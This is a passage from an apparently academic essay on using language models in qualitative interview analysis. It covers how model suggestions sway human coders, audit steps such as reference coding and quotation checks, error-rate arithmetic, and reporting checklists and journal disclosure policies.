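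Goh also makes a moral argument for using models. Without AI, the classroom study would have taken two research assistants most of an academic year, and poorly funded teams may never analyse such material at all, so the people in it go unheard. This is a good reason to use models for large collections that already exist. It is less convincing for new reflexive studies, which do not need hundreds of interviews, so a team can limit itself to the number it can analyse carefully.

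### Three claims that need different evidence

People on both sides often conflate three claims: that a model cannot interpret, that a researcher who uses one interprets less, and that the result is by definition not reflexive analysis. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

| Claim | What bears on it | What a better model would change |
|---|---|---|
| A model cannot interpret | Blind comparisons, if "interpret" means producing readings that the data support; no test of output, if it means understanding them | A great deal in the first sense, nothing in the second |
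| A researcher who uses a model interprets less | Studies of what researchers do and notice with and without one | Possibly makes it worse |
| The result is not reflexive analysis | What the term means and what the method is for | Nothing |

The evidence on the first claim is mixed but increasingly favorable to models. In the tests of codes and themes, models missed irony and produced headings where an analyst wanted an argument, but experts preferred some of their readings. These results don't address the stricter sense of "interpretation". That sense may not matter much for a single passage, since a reading of the nurse's answer needs support from what she said and how she said it, whether a person or a model proposed it.

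The claim that researchers interpret less when they use a model has the least direct evidence in this debate. A fair test would give similar researchers the same interviews, let half of them use a model, and record how often they went back to the recordings, which readings they considered and what they missed. Goh's example suggests that disagreeing with a model can deepen an analysis. Similarly, the coders in the medical education study noticed excitement they had passed over after GPT-4o labelled it. But Couto Teixeira and colleagues cite a warning that beginners and even experts may come to rely on the codes a model suggests. The Saudi researcher who spent a month transcribing by hand valued what the work taught her, and a tool that saves such work may also remove the learning. A better model would not solve this, because a busy researcher has less reason to go back to the data as the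 model's mistakes become rarer.

The claim about definition does not depend on experiments. If reflexive thematic analysis means themes that a positioned researcher has developed through her own engagement with the data, then themes that a model developed do not qualify, however perceptive they are. This is a legitimate use of the term, and Braun and Clarke have a strong say in what it means. But the definition determines only what to call the work. An analysis that falls outside it can still be sound as a codebook study, provided that the researchers describe it as one and meet that standard. The definition also excludes only themes that a model developed. To exclude a researcher who consulted a model, one must also assume that consulting it displaces her own work, which is the claim about people and needs evidence.

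One defence of human analysis would apply even if models could do everything an analyst does. In Causal Map's *AI and the wider world* (2025), a signatory of Friese's reply imagines a woman who, in 2040 or sooner, is writing a master's thesis on how the media received female pop artists. An AI could produce a hundred thousand versions of it at once, complete with a made-up account of how the work had changed her. She writes it herself anyway, because she wants to find her own way through the choices and put her name to the result. This is a convincing reason for her to write the thesis herself, but a weaker one for human analysis in the study of the rota. A hospital manager who reads that study wants to know how the rota affects nurses, and has little interest in how the research changed its author.

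### A rival reading

Suppose the researcher on the island has read the interview and coded the nurse's answer as "satisfaction with the rota". She gives the passage to a local model and asks how else someone might read it. The model suggests that the nurse feels guilty about the Sundays she still works, or that she is complaining ironically. The researcher had not thought of irony. She returns to the recording and hears that the nurse says "wonderful" in a flat voice. She then asks about the old rota and learns that the nurse already had every second Sunday off. In her report she argues for "ironic complaint", citing the voice, the old rota and the fact that nobody else on the island can do the nurse's job.

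None of that support came from the model. This is human-led analysis by Greenhalgh's distinction, and it is hard to see what the researcher would have gained by refusing the suggestion. The letter still excludes it, because choosing a code is part of the analysis. A defender of the letter could say that a colleague who made the same suggestion would bring a history that the researcher could ask about. That is a real difference, but she would have to test the colleague's reading against the recording in the same way.

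To be reflexive, she should also work out why she missed the irony and write down the reason. Perhaps she had spent a year designing rotas and wanted this one to succeed.

The researcher formed her own view before asking the model. If she had asked first, its list might have limited the interpretations she considered. The nurse could also have been speaking to her own manager, whom she expected to read the report, but the researcher had not thought of this and it was not on the model's list.

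### A critic for a finished theme

The researcher later develops a theme she calls "Thanking the employer for what has not arrived". She argues that nurses with only one possible employer phrase their complaints as praise. She asks the model to search all forty interviews for passages that count against this, a use that Ibrahim and colleagues recommend. It finds a nurse who praises the rota just as warmly, although she has resigned and is about to leave the island. This nurse has nothing to fear from the employer, so her praise may be sincere. The researcher rereads that interview and narrows the theme.

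Guba and Lincoln asked for an outside critic and a search for contradicting cases long before language models existed, and this use serves the same purpose. The researcher can check the passages the model finds but not the ones it misses, so an empty result would be poor evidence that nothing contradicts the theme. She also has to be willing to overrule the model, because a model asked for objections will nearly always supply some. One likely objection is that "wonderful" should be taken literally. If she accepts that without going back to the recording, she has let the model do the interpreting.

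### A theme to approve

In the last case the researcher has only skimmed the interviews. The model codes them, groups the codes and writes a theme called "Gratitude as self-protection", with a page of argument and quotations from three nurses. The quotations are genuine and the argument is good. She reads the theme, finds it convincing, changes a few words and approves it.

The theme may well be right, and may even be the one she would have reached after two months of work. But she has not made it in the reflexive sense. She can't say which other themes she rejected, why these three nurses matter more than the rest, or how her own view of the rota affected the result. Nguyen-Trung and Friese hold that a candidate becomes a theme only when researchers decide that it is meaningful. Her approval alone doesn't meet their standard, because they also expect the researcher to check whether the theme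 has good grounds in the data and whether it overlooks tensions or contrary cases, and she has checked neither.

If the researcher would also have approved an equally fluent case from the model for "Relief at the new rota", her approval is not evidence about the nurses. In practice the model has the authority in this study, but it cannot answer for a finding, so in principle nobody has it. Causal Map's *Lonely in London response* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study where an AI analysed people's accounts of loneliness. In it, the author promises reviewers to write about moments of wanting to intervene, and about how it felt that "no actual person is the author".

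The researcher could still save the study by putting the page aside, reading all forty interviews, looking for nurses whose gratitude protects nobody, and revising the theme where it fails. She might then keep the model's title and be able to defend it as her own. This would be harder than starting without the page, because she would be reading the interviews with a persuasive account of them already in mind.

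## Checking a model-assisted analysis

When a researcher reads a model's output and corrects what looks wrong, the arrangement goes by the name "human in the loop". It is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people tend to accept plausible suggestions and because the output does not contain the passages that the model overlooked. A sounder audit has seven steps, and the first two come before anyone looks at the model's answers:

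1. Freeze the transcripts and record the model version, prompts and settings.
2. Code a random sample of the material by hand.
3. Compare the model's codes with that sample, including passages the model left uncoded.
4. Match every quotation to the transcript.
5. Search for passages that contradict each theme.
6. Rerun the analysis with another model and with reworded prompts.
7. Keep a record that lets an outsider trace each finding back to the participants' words.

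### Freezing the data and the model

The team saves a read-only copy of the transcripts and gives the model that copy every time. If someone later listens to a nurse's recording and restores a missing "Well", the team saves the corrected transcript as a new version and reruns that interview. Without separate versions, nobody can tell whether a code changed because of the text or because of the model.

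A company can update or withdraw a hosted model, so the team needs to record the full version name and the date, not just "ChatGPT". If the model is open, the team can keep a copy. Salgado and colleagues point out that chat websites often use an intermediate temperature without showing it. They suggest using a program to send the same prompt with each transcript and save every output with its prompt and settings.

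The saved outputs matter because the team may be unable to reproduce them. When Liu and colleagues repeated their coding of the educators' messages with the same settings, between 71 and 99 per cent of the results matched exactly, depending on the model.

### Coding a sample before seeing the model's answers

In reference coding, people carefully code a sample, and the team compares the model's coding with theirs. The team draws the sample at random, with enough material from each group it plans to compare. It can later use the same sample to correct counts statistically. If the team uses part of the sample to improve the prompt, it has to keep the rest for the final test.

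The coders should finish coding before they see the model's codes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, showed why in an experiment with 410 online workers. Most of the material came from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and community workers had written a codebook of 20 labels for it. Five people coded each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it.

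When workers coded without suggestions, their majorities applied 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When workers saw GPT-4's labels while coding, the figure was 81 to 87 per cent, depending on how the screen presented the labels. The shift occurred even in the version that told workers the suggestions came from AI.

GPT-4's suggested labels changed what a reader would conclude about the conversations. When people coded unaided, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination, with 4 excerpts. When coders saw the suggestions, it had 19. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. The same labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided coders and 0.79 against the coders who had seen them. Coders felt more confident with suggestions but were no faster.

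A reference sample made by coders who saw the model's suggestions cannot test the model, because it partly copies the model's answers. The assisted coders may still have been right, since the codebook left room for judgement and a suggestion may have drawn their attention to something real.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, found a similar shift among policy experts, who may be harder to sway than online workers. Four experts each coded one interview about AI policy in India unaided and another with GPT-4's labels in view. Average agreement with GPT-4 (κ) was 0.44 without the labels and 0.72 with them, and the experts worked more than twice as fast with the labels.

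In an earlier stage of the same study, two of the experts drew up a list of 27 topics unaided. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22, mostly merged and deleted entries, and ended with 12. With only two people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. But the final list, which all four agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended keeping even though it took up little of the text.

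### What a reviewer is likely to catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The task had a definite right answer, and the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82 per cent of the mistyped figures but just 31 per cent of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted. Mistaking a nurse's irony for praise is more like misunderstanding a rule than mistyping a number, so a reviewer could easily miss it.

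Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the others did. They were no less accurate overall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

A human reviewer can remove obvious mistakes, but neither her approval nor agreement between several reviewers who saw the same suggestions is independent evidence that a code is right. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five coders applied 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and 38 per cent when the screen highlighted those labels in advance.

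A team can improve the review by having reviewers write their own codes before they see the model's, at least for a random sample of the material. It can also insert some codes it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers correct. Rejecting a code should take no more effort than accepting it.

### Passages the model did not flag

Suppose the team asks a model to find every complaint about the rota in 1,000 segments, of which 120 contain one. The model flags 100 segments, 90 of which contain such a complaint.

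| | Contains a complaint | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Model does not | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

A careful reviewer who reads only the 100 segments flagged as complaints will remove the 10 errors, and the remaining 90 will look excellent. But she will miss a quarter of all the complaints, because another 30 are among the 900 segments she didn't read.

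A random sample of 100 unflagged segments would contain about 3 of the missing complaints. Multiplying by nine to cover all the unflagged segments gives an estimate of 27 omissions, compared with 90 correct finds. This estimate is rough, because finding 3 in a sample of 100 is compatible with anything from about 6 to about 75 omissions in all, and about 3% of such samples would contain none. A team that needs a more precise figure has to read more of the unflagged material.

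Reading only the flagged material can make a team choose the wrong model. Of the five models that Liu and colleagues compared, GPT-4o had the highest share of codes that the human coders had also assigned, at half. But it found only 27 per cent of the humans' codes and left 41 per cent of the messages uncoded, compared with 2 per cent for the humans. Claude Opus 4.8, which the expert liked best when judging blind, came fourth on the first measure but found 50 per cent of the humans' codes.

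Some researchers try to save time by sending reviewers only the doubtful cases. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses the model's stated confidence to help choose which coded sentences to audit. In its test on interview transcripts, GPT-5.2 stood in for the human auditor, so the result shows how well the method recovers a stronger model's codes, which may differ from a person's.

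Stated confidence also means different things in different models. In the educators' messages, Opus's codes matched the humans' 17 per cent of the time at its lowest confidence and 83 per cent at 0.9 or above. GPT-4o never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a rule to review everything below that level would have saved no work. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores between 0.5 and 0.9 carried almost no information. The models scored only the codes they had assigned, so the scores could not identify codes they had missed.

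### Matching quotations to the transcript

The simple program that looks for invented quotations should search the frozen transcript, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. It should also confirm that the words come from the right interview and that the participant said them. Before deleting a quotation that does not match, someone should look for the nearest passage in the transcript, because the model may have altered something a participant said.

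A quotation can match the transcript and still be unfair, so the researcher also has to read the sentences before and after it, and should listen to the recording when an argument depends on the quotation.

That takes time, so a team with thousands of quotations may check a random sample. Suppose it checks 300 and finds nothing wrong. This does not mean that no faulty quotations exist. If a share *p* of all the quotations is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

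(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean quotations, 3/300 is 1 per cent, so the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that under 1 per cent are faulty. Thirty clean quotations support only "under 10 per cent". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Surgeons face the same temptation, to call a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

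The rule applies only when the check finds no errors. One faulty quotation in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent. The rule also assumes that the checker would notice every fault. If a reviewer catches only 31 per cent of errors, as participants in Beck and colleagues' study did with the hardest kind, finding none in 300 codes supports only the claim that the error rate is under about 3 per cent. The limit also applies only to the sample as a whole. If 30 of the 300 quotations came from nurses who work alone, the team can say only that the error rate for those nurses' quotations is under 10 per cent.

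### Contrary passages and reruns

The researcher should write down what would count against a theme before searching for passages that contradict it. For the theme "Thanking the employer for what has not arrived", counterevidence might be warm praise from a nurse who has other job offers, or an open complaint from one who has none. A model can begin the search, but it may miss passages, so someone should also read a few whole interviews that contributed nothing to the theme.

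In *Position*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 studies that used language models for thematic analysis and found no accepted way to evaluate the themes. Among other measures, they propose reporting how many passages fall under at least one theme and how many participants each theme represents. Researchers can also use these measures to look for passages and participants that no theme covers, which are the most likely source of objections. Jeldtoft and Yousef's workflow keeps codes that fit no theme in a separate pool. They suggest that these codes may have little support in the data, which is often true, but a leftover code may also be the only code that reflects an unusual participant.

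Rerunning the analysis shows how much a finding depends on choices the team could reasonably have made differently. The team should change one thing at a time, first the wording of the prompt and then the model, or it will not know what caused a difference. It should also decide beforehand how many reruns to do, and report all of them.

A finding is somewhat more credible if it holds when the model is changed. In the educators' messages, a human coder had also assigned 12 per cent of the codes that only one of the five models assigned, and 63 per cent of those that all five assigned. The other 37 per cent of the unanimous codes had no support from the human coders, although the blind expert sometimes agreed with the models in such disputes.

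Passages that the model codes differently across runs are worth having a person review. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), which simulated discussions between AI coders, recommends using labels such as "Undecidable" to identify where coding may be inaccurate.

### The audit trail

An audit trail is a record of data versions, prompts, outputs and decisions that lets another person retrace the analysis. A team can test its trail by asking a colleague from outside the project to trace one finding back to the transcript without help.

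Jeldtoft and Yousef designed their workflow to make this possible. The model writes the codes and themes, but an ordinary program tracks which segment each one came from, so the model cannot lose or invent a link. The model must also justify each code and its placement under a theme. A reviewer can dispute these explanations, but they are not a record of how the model reached its answer. Salgado and colleagues cite evidence that even the reasoning steps models display may not match their internal computations.

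*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how software developers discuss the burden of AI-assisted work, is a fairly good example of current practice. It names the model (Opus 4.6, used through Claude Code), states what the model did at each step, and gives a detailed account in an online supplement. The first author revised the codebook ten times with the model's help and made the final decisions on structural changes. Claude Code then filtered the full collection for relevant discussions and coded what remained, and the first author reviewed the output of both passes. An auditor would still want to see a random sample of the rejected discussions, since the coding pass could not recover any that the filter wrongly removed.

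### Auditing an interpretation

Error rates are of little use in a reflexive study, except for the quotations. An auditor can still ask whether the researcher had grounds for her reading and took other readings seriously. To answer, she needs the researcher's memos, which are short dated notes on why she accepted or refused a suggestion. An invented memo about the nurse might read:

> I rejected the model's suggestion, "satisfaction with the rota", because her voice is flat on "wonderful" and she already had every second Sunday off. But I have worked hospital weekends and may be reading my own complaint into her words. I should ask her what she thought of the old rota.

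Another person can argue with this memo, whereas the word "refused" alone would give her nothing to argue with.

In *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*, Nyaaba, Min and colleagues (2026) examined the logs, edits and memos of three experienced researchers who each used a customised GPT to analyse an interview transcript about teacher education in Ghana. The researchers modified, deleted and rejected the tool's codes, added their own and wrote comments. They found codes in the participants' own words the most reliable. The tool's more abstract codes needed more work, often because they were too literal or had lost the emotion or context of a remark.

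A serious gap in a log of changes is that it gives no reason for suggestions the researcher accepted without comment. Because people are so easily swayed by suggestions, acceptances need memos at least as much as refusals do. Writing a memo for each of several hundred codes is unrealistic, but a researcher can write them for the passages on which a theme depends. For those passages, she should also describe the best rival reading and the evidence that led her to reject it. If there was no such evidence, the report should present both readings.

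An outside critic is most useful if she reads the passages before seeing the theme, for the same reason that reference coders should work before seeing the model's codes. The same caution applies when the researcher returns to participants. A nurse who is given a page of fluent argument about her gratitude may simply agree with it. The researcher will learn more by first asking what she meant by "wonderful", then showing her both readings and recording whether her answer changed the theme.

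### DeTAILS and its user study

*DeTAILS* (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025) describes a desktop program that creates part of this record as the researcher works. She supplies research questions and background papers, and a model proposes concepts, then codes and finally themes. After each step, she can edit the proposals or give written feedback and ask for new ones. The program stores every code with its quotation and an explanation. It discards any quotation it cannot find word for word in the source. This is safe but strict, because it also removes genuine remarks with one altered word. The program is designed for Reddit discussions but can also load plain text files, such as interviews, and run with a local model.

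Eighteen researchers, ranging from beginners to people with more than ten years' experience, tried the program. In sessions of about two hours, each used it with Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse 30 discussions from a Reddit forum of their choice. The analysis took about 33 minutes. The paper compares this with seven or eight hours by hand, but no participant did the manual version. Participants rated the program's usefulness at 4.2 out of 5 and valued being able to inspect and correct its output. One expert said that in a real study she would probably spend a week checking the output, which would use up the time saved.

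The program's suggestions closely matched what participants kept, with average F1 scores of 0.90 for the first round of codes and 1.00 for the themes, which participants left essentially unchanged. Sharma and colleagues present this as strong alignment, but it could just as well be the drift that other experiments found, since participants started from the suggestions and had no themes of their own to compare them with. Several participants also complained in interviews that the output lacked nuance, which fits poorly with perfect agreement.

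The paper also reports that participants mostly questioned the model's suggestions and seldom their own assumptions, so reflexivity was reduced to checking the model's output. Changes in the program carry forward to later steps but not back to earlier ones, which makes it awkward to rethink codes after developing a theme. The program does not yet include reflexive memos, audit trails or markers separating the researcher's contributions from the model's, which the paper leaves to future versions. A researcher who uses the 2025 program can show which quotation supports a code, but she has to record elsewhere why she accepted the code.

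## What researchers are asked to disclose

Readers can judge a model-assisted analysis only from what the researchers report, and most have reported little. Kempny and colleagues checked how 75 qualitative studies published between 2020 and May 2025 reported their use of language models. Nearly all named the model, usually a version of GPT. But 56 (75 per cent) gave no settings, such as temperature, and 34 (45 per cent) did not report whether the researchers had used a chat website, a program that sends requests to the model's provider, or a copy on their own machine. Ten (13 per cent) gave no details of their prompts, and another 19 described them only in general terms.

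Agreement between models and human coders ranged from 36 to 99 per cent, and readers need the missing details to interpret so wide a range. In one of the studies, refining the prompt raised κ from about 0.47 to about 0.79. In another, on Japanese interviews, ChatGPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time on themes such as "personal experience" but only about 30 per cent on themes such as "fate".

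The review also reports that people verified the model's output in 97 per cent of the studies, but this figure seems to come from a count of 73 studies that addressed the need for manual review. A study can address that need without saying who checked what. Some researchers may also have checked only the passages that the model had coded.

Since 2007, health researchers have had a checklist for reporting interviews and focus groups, the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research (COREQ). *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (Fehring, Frings and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one of COREQ's 32 items applies to language models. Under that item, researchers report what software they used to manage the data, so a team could comply fully by answering "ChatGPT".

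### The GUIDE-LLM checklist

To follow GUIDE-LLM, a newer checklist for behavioural and social science, researchers must disclose much more. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues describe it in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). They developed it using the Delphi method, in which experts vote on a list in rounds and the organisers revise it between rounds. A core team of ten drew up 29 items, and in autumn 2025 a panel of 68 experts rated each one on a five-point scale. The team then merged overlapping items, dropped one on environmental impact, and asked 80 experts to vote yes or no on each of the remaining 22. Fourteen items passed by getting more than two-thirds of the votes.

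| Group | What authors report (share of experts in favour) |
|---|---|
| Scope | What they used the model for (98%); how far they automated the work (74%) |
| Model | Name, size, exact version and date of use (100%); how they accessed it (85%); settings (94%); any customisation (84%); whether it remembered earlier sessions (79%) |
| Prompts | The exact prompts (99%); any standing instructions to the model (88%) |
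| Data | How they handled personal or sensitive data (75%) |
| Validation | How people checked the output (85%); any later processing of it (78%) |
| Reproducibility | Whether they shared the code that ran the model (85%) |
| Competing interests | Funding, free access and other ties (73%) |

Some of these items seem minor but can affect an analysis. If a chat product retains information from earlier sessions, a theme the researcher discussed in March may influence the codes it suggests in April. The means of access matters because a company may give the model on its chat website instructions that it would not receive from a researcher's own program. *The ethics of using generative AI for qualitative data analysis*, an editorial in the *Information Systems Journal*, describes an offer that the item on personal data would cover. The makers of ATLAS.ti, a qualitative analysis program, offered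 to analyse researchers' data for free in exchange for using the data to train their AI tool.

Eight items failed the second vote, and the checklist's website now offers them as optional. They include possible bias in the model's behaviour (60 per cent in favour), comparison with other models or methods (49 per cent) and the reasons for the prompt's design (36 per cent). The item on conversation transcripts fell one vote short. Several experts told the team informally that they had voted against items they considered valuable because those items would not apply to every study.

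The core checklist therefore covers most of what another team would need to repeat the model's work, but less of what a reader needs to decide whether to believe the conclusions. In a study that compares groups, the optional item on bias may matter most, because it covers non-random errors.

The panel's make-up may have contributed to this. Its most common fields were computational social science and AI, and the paper does not list qualitative research among the fields. The voters and the authors were also largely the same people, because the team offered co-authorship to participants. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say it is common in Delphi studies.

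### COREQ+LLM

Fehring and colleagues are developing COREQ+LLM, an extension of COREQ specifically for qualitative studies. The first step was the review of 75 studies, by largely the same team. The second is a Delphi study in which experts rate each proposed item from 1 to 5. The team adds an item to the checklist if more than 75 per cent of the experts rate it 4 or 5, and drops it if 50 per cent or fewer do. The team merges or rewords items that fall between these thresholds, shows the experts a summary of the group's ratings and comments, and asks them to vote again. Up to 20 experts then meet to settle remaining disagreements, and three to five researchers try out the draft.

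A 2026 conference abstract, *COREQ+LLM*, reports that 141 experts were taking part and that early results showed high agreement. The proposed domains include the role and qualifications of the people who operate the model, the study's theoretical framework, and the model's role in the analysis. Others cover access and settings, how the prompts changed, how the researchers managed context across sessions, validation, efforts to reduce bias, and ethics. These domains would fill a gap in GUIDE-LLM, which does not cover who operated the model or how that person's outlook may have shaped the exchange.

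The team planned to publish the checklist in December 2025, but it had probably not appeared by late November 2026. The checklist would almost certainly cite its own protocol, *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*. At that time, the journal's page for the protocol listed eleven works that cited it, including the review of 75 studies but not the finished checklist.

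### Journals, publishers and funders

A checklist has little force until a journal adopts it, and journals differ on whether authors may use models at all. *Qualitative Psychology*, published by the American Psychological Association (APA), has one of the strictest policies. In *A consideration of the ethics and methodological integrity of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's editors prohibit using AI to collect, analyse or interpret data. They also refuse AI-assisted literature reviews, descriptions of methods and drafts of findings, and do not accept AI as the sole or unchecked source of references.

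The editors do provide guidance on using AI for translation and on citing AI-generated content. Their guidance on translation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy. If a translator is also an analyst, as Temple and Young argued, then using a model to translate interviews already means using it to interpret them.

APS Press, the publisher of the American Philosophical Society, refuses work if language models have affected its arguments or style. This covers using them for analysis and summarising as well as writing. Its policy on style is much stricter than the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which underpin many medical journals' policies. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes spelling and grammar checks as generally acceptable and asks editors to consider AI-generated content in the context of the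 work. In every case, authors should check that their content is accurate.

The *Science* journals require authors to report the tool and its version, and in some cases the prompts, according to Nair, who writes for Enago, a company that sells services to authors. Nair describes a broad consensus among publishers and funders that researchers may use generative AI if they are open about its role and remain accountable for the work. Applied to funded research, this standard would permit almost any use of a model in analysis, and it gives a team little guidance on what to report.

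Disclosure rules vary even within one discipline. *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing* finds that the policies of the publisher SAGE, the APA and the Association for Psychological Science differ on whether authors must disclose routine AI copyediting. Many of these policies are new. In late 2023, only about a third of 162 scientific publishers had a public policy on authors' use of chatbots, according to an audit that Cwik (2026) cites in *Disclosure is not documentation*.

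A shared standard is some way off. The International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) favours reporting in proportion to the AI's involvement, but leaves open which uses authors should disclose, where the statement should go and whether disclosure should be mandatory.

For now, a team that has a model apply a codebook to forty interviews could probably publish the study in a journal that follows the ICMJE recommendations if it describes the model's role, but it could not publish in *Qualitative Psychology*, however carefully it had checked the codes. The team needs to know this before it starts coding, because it cannot easily remove the model's influence from the analysis afterwards.

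### Where editors draw the line

Editors who accept AI use still differ on when authors need to disclose it. For *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025) interviewed 18 editors between January and May 2025, 14 from health professions education journals and 4 from general medical journals. Most expected authors to name the tool, say what they had used it for and take responsibility for the result. They saw no need to disclose spelling and grammar tools. All of them wanted authors to disclose "substantial" use, but they defined it differently. Some drew the line at intellectual work, and one called the boundary "a very gray line".

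The editors also disagreed about how much detail authors should give. One would not care about the prompt behind a summary but would want to see the prompt if a model had drafted the discussion section. Another thought a disclosure should let others replicate the work, but a colleague dismissed this because the same prompt can produce different answers.

Nearly half of the editors did not know how their own journal's submission system asked about AI. Most believed that peer reviewers could not see authors' answers. This is a serious flaw for a model-assisted analysis, because reviewers are supposed to judge the method. Lingard and colleagues advise authors to put the disclosure in the manuscript, preferably in the methods section.

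The editors were mostly talking about help with writing, and many had seen few disclosures of any kind. Substantial use should be easier to identify in analysis. Coding interviews is part of the research, so using a model to do it would probably count as substantial under any of the editors' definitions.

### A statement for a forty-interview study

Cwik distinguishes disclosure, a short statement that authors used AI and what they used it for, from documentation, a structured record of how they used it. Cwik considers disclosure enough when AI corrects grammar, but asks for documentation when it supports coding, analysis or interpretation. The record should cover the task, the model, the type of input, the prompts, what the researchers did with the output and how they checked it.

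Suppose a team has interviewed forty nurses, half of whom work alone. The left column of the table, read from top to bottom, is a statement the team could print in its methods section. The right column shows how much each part helps a reader judge whether the findings are valid.

| Disclosure statement | Does it help a reader judge validity? |
|---|---|
| A language model applied our 12 codes to the transcripts of 40 interviews. We wrote the codebook and developed the themes ourselves. | Partly. It shows where the model's errors could enter. |
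| We ran Gemma 4 on a university computer in August 2026, at temperature 0. The supplement gives the exact version. | A little. Another team could repeat the coding, but would probably repeat its mistakes too. |
| The supplement also contains the codebook, the prompts and our program. | Yes. Readers can see whether the definition of "ironic complaint" is clear. |
| Participants agreed to this use of their interviews. | No. This is about ethics. |
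| Before seeing the model's codes, two of us coded 600 randomly chosen speaking turns, half of them from nurses who work alone. | Yes. The model could not influence the codes used to test it. |
| We found "ironic complaint" in 20 turns from each group. The model found 9 of the 20 from nurses who work alone and 16 of the 20 from the others. | Yes, more than anything else in the statement. |
| We therefore recoded all 40 interviews for this code by hand. | Yes. It shows that the team acted on the problem. |
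| We checked every quotation against the recording. | Yes, for the wording, though not for whether the choice of quotations is fair. |
| One of us has designed hospital rotas and at first read several complaints as thanks. Her notes on the passages behind each theme are in the project archive. | Yes. Readers can consider how her background affected the interpretation. |
| No AI company funded this study. | Indirectly. It rules out one reason to favour the model. |
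| We reviewed all AI-assisted output and take full responsibility for this article. | No. It says who is accountable, but gives no evidence that the review was any good. |

A statement that gave only the tool, the task and an acceptance of responsibility would meet the basic expectations of most of the editors, but its readers would not learn that the model had missed more than half of the ironic complaints from nurses who work alone. A team could also leave this out while following the core items of GUIDE-LLM, which cover how people validated the output. Differences between groups fall under the optional item on bias. With only 20 turns in each group, the difference may partly be due to chance, but checking one code by hand in forty interviews is little work if it avoids a false finding.

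The team may be unable to publish everything it mentions. Prompts that include examples from real interviews could identify a participant. Cwik's solution is to publish a redacted version and keep the full record private.

### Objections and replies

A study can follow GUIDE-LLM and still contain a poor analysis, because GUIDE-LLM does not require any particular method of validation or level of accuracy. A study could satisfy it by reporting that one author had glanced at the codes. The developers intended this because they wanted to make methods visible without prescribing them. Their approach is reasonable up to a point, since such a report lets readers discount the findings, which they could not do if told only that "the authors verified all output".

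Once a company withdraws a model, other researchers cannot repeat the work, even if they know the exact version. Feuerriegel and colleagues also note that some leading models, such as GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature. They call reporting settings a necessary first step, but accept that it does not guarantee reproducible results. Open models and saved outputs reduce the problem. Kempny and colleagues add that reporting technical details helps others repeat the computation, but does not mean that another analyst should reach the same interpretation.

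Authors may also fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. One editor told Lingard and colleagues that, according to the journal's form, ticking the AI box would not affect the decision. But the editor had seen colleagues raise a paper for discussion because its authors had ticked the box, and concluded that "we're talking out of both sides of our mouth". Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that authors may worry either way, since a journal could mark down a polished manuscript that discloses AI use and wonder why a clumsy one was written without it.

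Few authors disclose AI use. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* reports that up to 6 per cent of submissions to JAMA Network's medical journals disclosed it, compared with 5.7 per cent of submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals in 2024. The letter suggests that authors disagree about which uses they should report. Some may also be afraid to disclose, but these rates do not show how much each reason contributes. In a survey of eating-disorder researchers that Cwik cites, only about a third of those who used generative AI said they had disclosed it.

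Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, would let authors decide whether to disclose, partly because disclosure could increase bias against non-native English speakers. This is a good argument for writing assistance, where a reader can judge the finished text, but it does not apply to coding, because a reader of the article cannot see which passages a model misread. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, proposes matching disclosure to risk, in place of yes-or-no forms that treat language help and data interpretation alike. This might also reduce the stigma, since authors who had only corrected their grammar would no longer tick the same box as authors who had automated their analysis.

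*Qualitative Psychology* bans using a model to code data, so authors who disclose that they did so have good reason to fear rejection. Enforcing the ban therefore depends on those same authors being honest. ICMJE already warns editors that authors may not disclose AI use even when asked.

Some qualitative researchers object to checklists in general. Kempny and colleagues summarise criticisms that COREQ encourages standardised reports that oversimplify interpretive work, invites box-ticking, and covers only interviews and focus groups. They reply that COREQ+LLM should make the use of models more transparent without dictating a method, and that COREQ is a practical starting point because researchers and editors already know it. Feuerriegel and colleagues respond to the box-ticking criticism by saying that, in their experience, authors often omit even basic facts such as the model version or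 the prompts.

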